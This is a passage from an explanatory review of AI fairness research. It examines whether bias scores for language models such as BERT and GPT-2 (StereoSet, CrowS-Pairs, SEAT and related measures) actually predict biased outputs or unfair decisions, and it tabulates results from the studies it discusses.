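The formula adds the differences before taking the absolute value, so opposite biases cancel out. Suppose a model gives "she" 0.8 and "he" 0.2 in a blank about a nurse, and "she" 0.2 and "he" 0.8 in a blank about an engineer. The differences are 0.6 and −0.6, and the total is 0, even though the model follows both stereotypes. A second model that gives "she" 0.55 and "he" 0.45 in both blanks has a total of 0.2, so it looks more biased. If the formula took the absolute value of each difference first, the totals would be 1.2 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

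The team's software may have worked that way. One of their examples has seven gendered words, three female and four male, and a total difference of 6.85. To reach that total under the printed formula, BERT would have to assign near-certain probability to the same gender in all seven places. With either version, longer passages can get higher totals because they contain more gendered words. This matters because the team looked for the most biased passages to use as training examples.

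They then rewrote the gendered words in these examples and trained BERT on them. One method replaced "he" with "they", and another used phrases such as "he or she". The table compares the gender scores for these methods with those for uncorrected BERT and two earlier methods. All corrected versions used 100 training examples.

| Version of BERT | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
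|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 60.28 | 84.17 | 57.25 |
| Sent-Debias | 59.22 | 84.17 | 53.82 |
| INLP | 58.21 | 83.39 | 55.73 |
| Neutral words ("they") | 60.81 | 83.59 | 56.49 |
| Paired phrases ("he or she") | 58.04 | 78.68 | 54.46 |

Paired phrases had the lowest stereotype score, only 0.17 points below INLP's, but reduced language ability far more. Thakur and colleagues attributed the loss to odd-sounding sentences. StereoSet's combined score also fell, from 70.30 to 69.95 in the team's table, so by that measure the correction made BERT slightly worse overall. The published formula gives lower combined values for the same component scores, 66.87 and 66.03, but these also show a decline.

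The improvement in the stereotype score is also uncertain. The appendix lists 59.43 instead of 58.04 for what appears to be the same method, data and number of examples, with a standard deviation of 1.72 across three runs. A drop from 60.28 to 59.43 is well within that variation. The main table shows a drop to 59.44 with only ten examples, the number the paper emphasises.

The team got better results when they took the training examples from StereoSet itself, and they attributed this to StereoSet's more explicit gender bias. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained on material from the test. The paper does not say whether the team excluded the training sentences from the evaluation. Nadeem and colleagues had provided no training set because they wanted to measure pretrained models, not models trained on StereoSet.

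### Do StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure stereotypes?

Both teams relied on StereoSet, which researchers still use, for example in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). The most detailed criticism came from Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). Four of the researchers read tests from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other datasets, listed the faults they found, and then checked random samples of 100 tests from both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

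| Dataset | No faults found | No faults, or only basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentence pairs | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

The second column shows that correcting the spelling would fix few of the tests. The paper's title refers to a StereoSet test labelled as being about race. The test gives a statement about liking Norwegian salmon, followed by a choice of whether an exchange student is more likely to star in art shows or on the football team. A CrowS-Pairs test compares a Scottish horse with an American one. Another pairs "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with a version in which Vince is rich, so a model that understands the sentence should prefer the supposed stereotype.

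These percentages reflect a strict standard, because one fault is enough to count against a test. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) had five annotators judge 100 examples from each dataset, and the majority rated 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of StereoSet's single-sentence examples as valid. A bias score needs well-controlled comparisons, which is a much stricter requirement than annotators agreeing that a sentence sounds like a stereotype.

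Blodgett and colleagues also questioned the 50% ideal. One StereoSet item asks whether a mother is caring or mean. A model that chose each word half the time would match the ideal, but it is unclear why anyone should want that. The item cannot detect the more harmful belief, that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it changes only the trait. CrowS-Pairs avoids this problem by changing the group instead. Neither dataset's scoring method includes a test of statistical significance, so a change of one or two points is hard to interpret.

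Faulty items explain only part of the disagreement between the two datasets. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) ran the gender items from both datasets on 19 original and corrected models. Tests that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, but the rank correlation was only 0.325 and not statistically significant (p = 0.174). It rose to 0.447 after the researchers repaired or removed faulty items.

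The remaining disagreement arose partly because the datasets had different mixes of stereotypes. Stereotypes about roles and behaviour, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5% of the repaired CrowS-Pairs items but 22.0% of StereoSet's. When the researchers weighted each kind of stereotype equally, the correlation reached 0.667.

The choice of test made a large difference for one of their models. Further training on text with the gender words swapped lowered BERT's score on the repaired CrowS-Pairs items, without the equal weighting, from 55.98 to 49.46, almost exactly the ideal of 50. Its StereoSet score fell only from 62.24 to 61.54.

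## Does a lower bias score mean less harm when the model is used?

A difference in embeddings or word probabilities harms someone only if it affects what people read or how a system treats them. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems, 54 of them about embeddings. For each paper, they noted which harm the researchers gave as their reason for the work and which harm the method addressed.

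The survey separates two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

| Concern | Papers that gave it as a motive | Papers whose method addressed it |
|---|---|---|
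| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with language linked to a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

About one paper in six named both a representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational harm, usually the unfair screening of job applications. Many of these papers cited the allocational harm to justify the work but didn't measure that harm. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to do this, because embeddings are often used in other systems.

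Blodgett and her co-authors made three recommendations. Researchers should draw on scholarship about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in themselves. They should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They should work with the communities a system affects, and question who has the power to decide what to build.

The survey includes an early version of Sent-Debias, which Liang, Morency and four others presented at a workshop in 2019. Blodgett and colleagues classed its method as addressing stereotyping and its motivation as vague or unstated. In the full paper, published in 2020 after the survey's search had ended, Liang and colleagues warn that systems built on biased embeddings can "unfairly discriminate against users", but they do not explain what that discrimination would be. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a very similar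 sentence from another paper for the same omission.

### What the three papers tested

Liang and colleagues open the 2020 paper by discussing the use of language technology in health care and legal systems, but their tests involved neither. They trained simple classifiers on the corrected embeddings and measured the classifiers' performance on three standard tasks.

| Task | BERT, before → after | ELMo, before → after |
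|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 92.7 → 89.1 | 89.6 → 90.0 |
| Judging grammar | 57.6 → 55.4 | 39.1 → 37.1 |
| Matching questions with answers | 91.3 → 90.6 | not reported |

These tests show that the corrected models remained useful, but they cannot show that the models became fairer, because an overall score doesn't show how the errors are divided between groups. A classifier with 90% overall accuracy could be right 90% of the time on both reviews that mention women and reviews that mention men, or 82% of the time on one set and 98% on the other.

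The missing comparison also makes BERT's 3.6-point drop on film reviews hard to interpret. The team expected some loss because earlier research had found that the labels in such datasets correlate with gender. The classifier may have stopped relying on a stereotype, or the correction may have damaged the embeddings. Separate error rates for reviews about men and women would have helped distinguish these explanations.

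In the 2021 paper, Liang and colleagues took their definition of representational bias from the survey and left allocational harm to future work. They warned that their results do not guarantee that a corrected model is safe in real use. Thakur and colleagues named job recommendation as an application that inherits bias from pretrained models. In their limitations section, they wrote that their work "in no way claims to reduce gender bias in general", especially in tasks the model is later used for, although they strongly believed their method had the potential to do so.

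All three papers test text about groups, but some harms come from how models treat text written by members of a group. The survey's main example is toxicity-detection software that rates tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. A platform that relies on this software may delete more of these speakers' posts. Swapping group words would not reveal this problem, because the tweets may not contain any.

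### Do embedding scores predict results in a task?

Researchers call a bias measure intrinsic if it is taken on the model itself, and extrinsic if it is taken on the model's results in a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared the two across hundreds of trained models. The study used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word the same embedding in every sentence.

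The team made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving finished word embeddings closer together or further apart. After each change, they ran the Word Embedding Association Test, SEAT's predecessor, and trained a program to do a task using the altered embeddings.

The extrinsic score was a gap in performance between groups. Suppose a hate speech detector catches 90 of 100 hateful posts about men and 80 of 100 about women. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it catches, is 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women, so the gap is 0.1. The team also measured gaps in precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

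If the intrinsic score predicted the extrinsic one, the two would rise and fall together. In one task, a program has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", for example, it has to link "she" to the farmer. On this task, the scores correlated moderately for word2vec but not for fastText. For hate speech in English, they showed no overall relationship, and in Spanish there was no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

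Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test methods that remove a gender subspace, such as Sent-Debias. They reasonably expected these methods to lower the association score without changing the task results, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together after debiasing.

Mismatched word lists caused part of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the extrinsic tests, so that both scores measured the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech detection. Even embeddings with an ideal association score of 0 left a gap of around 0.1 in the pronoun program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

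An intrinsic and an extrinsic measure can also agree because they use the same dataset. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad and colleagues found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and several extrinsic ones, but they computed both on the same data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test with different data for the intrinsic measure, and the correlation almost disappeared, with the intrinsic score accounting for only 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic one (r² = 0.025).

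### The same question for BERT and GPT-2

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, studied the kinds of model that Morency and his co-authors had tried to correct. They compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, on gender, race and religion. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then checked whether models whose scores varied a lot on an intrinsic measure also varied a lot on an extrinsic one.

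The table shows some of the correlations with generated text, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CEAT is an association test similar to SEAT, and toxicity here means abusive or hateful language.

| Intrinsic measure | Measure of generated text | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| StereoSet | Regard | −0.21 | −0.08 | not tested |
| CEAT | Toxicity | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
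| CEAT with toxicity words | Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The StereoSet results matter most for the 2021 paper, which reported both StereoSet and regard scores. None of StereoSet's correlations was significant. This is surprising for the stereotype measure, because the program that detected stereotypes in the generated text was trained partly on StereoSet.

The study could have missed moderate links, however. The researchers excluded seven models from the text-generation tests as unsuitable, which left 12. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

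The last two rows show how much the choice of words can matter. CEAT originally compared groups on pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic words instead, CEAT's correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but did not change for race. A developer who knows how the model will be used can therefore choose a more relevant intrinsic measure, though it may not work for every group.

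Extrinsic measures also have problems, since their results can change even when the model does not. In a small test with GPT-2, Cao and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Delobelle and colleagues had more encouraging results in an earlier comparison, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021). They trained five language models to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Some association tests correlated strongly with gender bias in those predictions, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less. But five models are too few to be conclusive, and scores also varied with the templates and embeddings the researchers chose.

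Both studies compared different models, rather than lowering one model's score with Sent-Debias or A-INLP and then looking for a change in its results.

### Does a correction survive further training?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether social biases from pretraining survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that carefully selecting the fine-tuning data was more promising.

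However, Steed and colleagues also found that simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no effect once a model had been pretrained. Both pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore contribute to the final bias.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that a bias correction can carry over when a model is trained on a new task. They first trained a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that penalised bias. They then replaced its final classification layer and trained it on a new task without further correction. Their tasks were hate speech detection, toxicity detection, predicting occupations from biographies, and working out whom pronouns refer to. The resulting models were less biased than models that had started from an uncorrected version.

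This approach changes the model's internal settings, whereas Sent-Debias edits only the finished embeddings. The 2020 team had to refit Sent-Debias after each round of task training. The 2023 method is closer to Jin and colleagues' approach, but Thakur and colleagues did not test whether its effect lasted through training on another task.

### Models that people instruct with prompts

Since then, many developers have switched from fine-tuning a model for each task to giving a general model written instructions, or prompts. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a bias in the model can affect the results more directly.

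Two studies support this expectation. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports a strong correlation between gender bias before and after prompting in models that, like GPT-2, predict the next token. The correlation was strong even when the models were prompted to be fair or biased. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports moderate to strong correlations and uses the same metric before and after prompting. This removes one explanation for the earlier disagreements, but it also makes agreement easier to obtain, much as a shared dataset did in Orgad and colleagues' study.

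Neither result shows that an association will affect a decision about a person. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that research on prompted models had mostly covered tasks such as summarising text rather than automated decisions.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested decisions with Chilean surnames, some of which earlier research had linked to wealthy neighbourhoods in Santiago. For each surname, eight language models divided 100 points between levels of university prestige and between types of secondary school. The association score was how many more high-status points a model gave to elite surnames than to common ones.

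The models then scored 192 invented profiles for university selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared in three versions with the same evidence, one with an elite surname, one with a common surname and one with no name. The last column shows how much an elite surname changed the score compared with a common one.

| Model | Extra status points | Change in decision score (standard deviations) |
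|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

Across the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the difference in decisions was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Gemini had the strongest association but no measurable difference in its decisions, while Llama had one of the weakest associations and the largest difference, though that difference was small.

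The association test also forced the models to guess. When they were allowed to decline, four of the eight always did. One of the four was GPT-5.4 Mini, which had given elite surnames 40.8 extra points when it had to guess.

The decision test detected a different problem in Qwen, which scored the same profiles lower when any surname was added. The penalty was 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have missed most of this penalty.

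Abdullah X tested eight models, too few for a precise correlation, and studied social class rather than gender or religion. The study also measured associations from answers to prompts, not from embeddings. Even so, it tests whether measured associations predict biased decisions, which a reader might assume of a SEAT score. For several models, that assumption would have greatly overstated the effect on decisions.

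According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), weak links between intrinsic and extrinsic scores have made researchers doubt whether intrinsic measures are worthwhile. Researchers still use them, though. The evaluation of RobustDebias, a correction method from February 2026, relies on SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

### Is a stereotype harmful without an unfair decision?

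One reply to these findings is that representational harm matters in its own right. If a model writes that a Muslim man was known for terrorism, the reader has already encountered the stereotype, which is a harm even if nobody can show that it led to someone losing a job. This is a good argument for measuring generated text, as the 2021 paper does with regard scores and human ratings, even though people rarely ask a model to complete openings such as "The woman was known for".

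The argument is much weaker for SEAT, because no user reads the 768 numbers in a BERT embedding. The numbers can affect someone only through what a program does with them, such as ranking search results, classifying a post or writing a sentence. A claim that a lower SEAT score reduces representational or allocational harm therefore still needs evidence linking the score to that harm.

Such a link would be useful in practice because one pretrained model can serve many applications, so a correction inside it could improve all of them at once. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) explains that this works only if the part of the model that researchers change causes the later behaviour. The study found that changing gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, also changed bias in a later task. This shows that embeddings can affect bias in later tasks, but it does not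 validate SEAT as a measure of how much they do so in BERT.

The 2021 paper's local bias score is more directly connected to generated text than StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are, because it uses next-word probabilities, which determine the words people see. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also use probabilities, but they test a model's preference between prewritten options. In Cao and colleagues' study, StereoSet scores did not track stereotypes in generated text, so they cannot replace examining what the model writes.

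Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised against using association tests to measure bias in models. They still recommended the tests for studying bias in human writing, a use that does not depend on an application.
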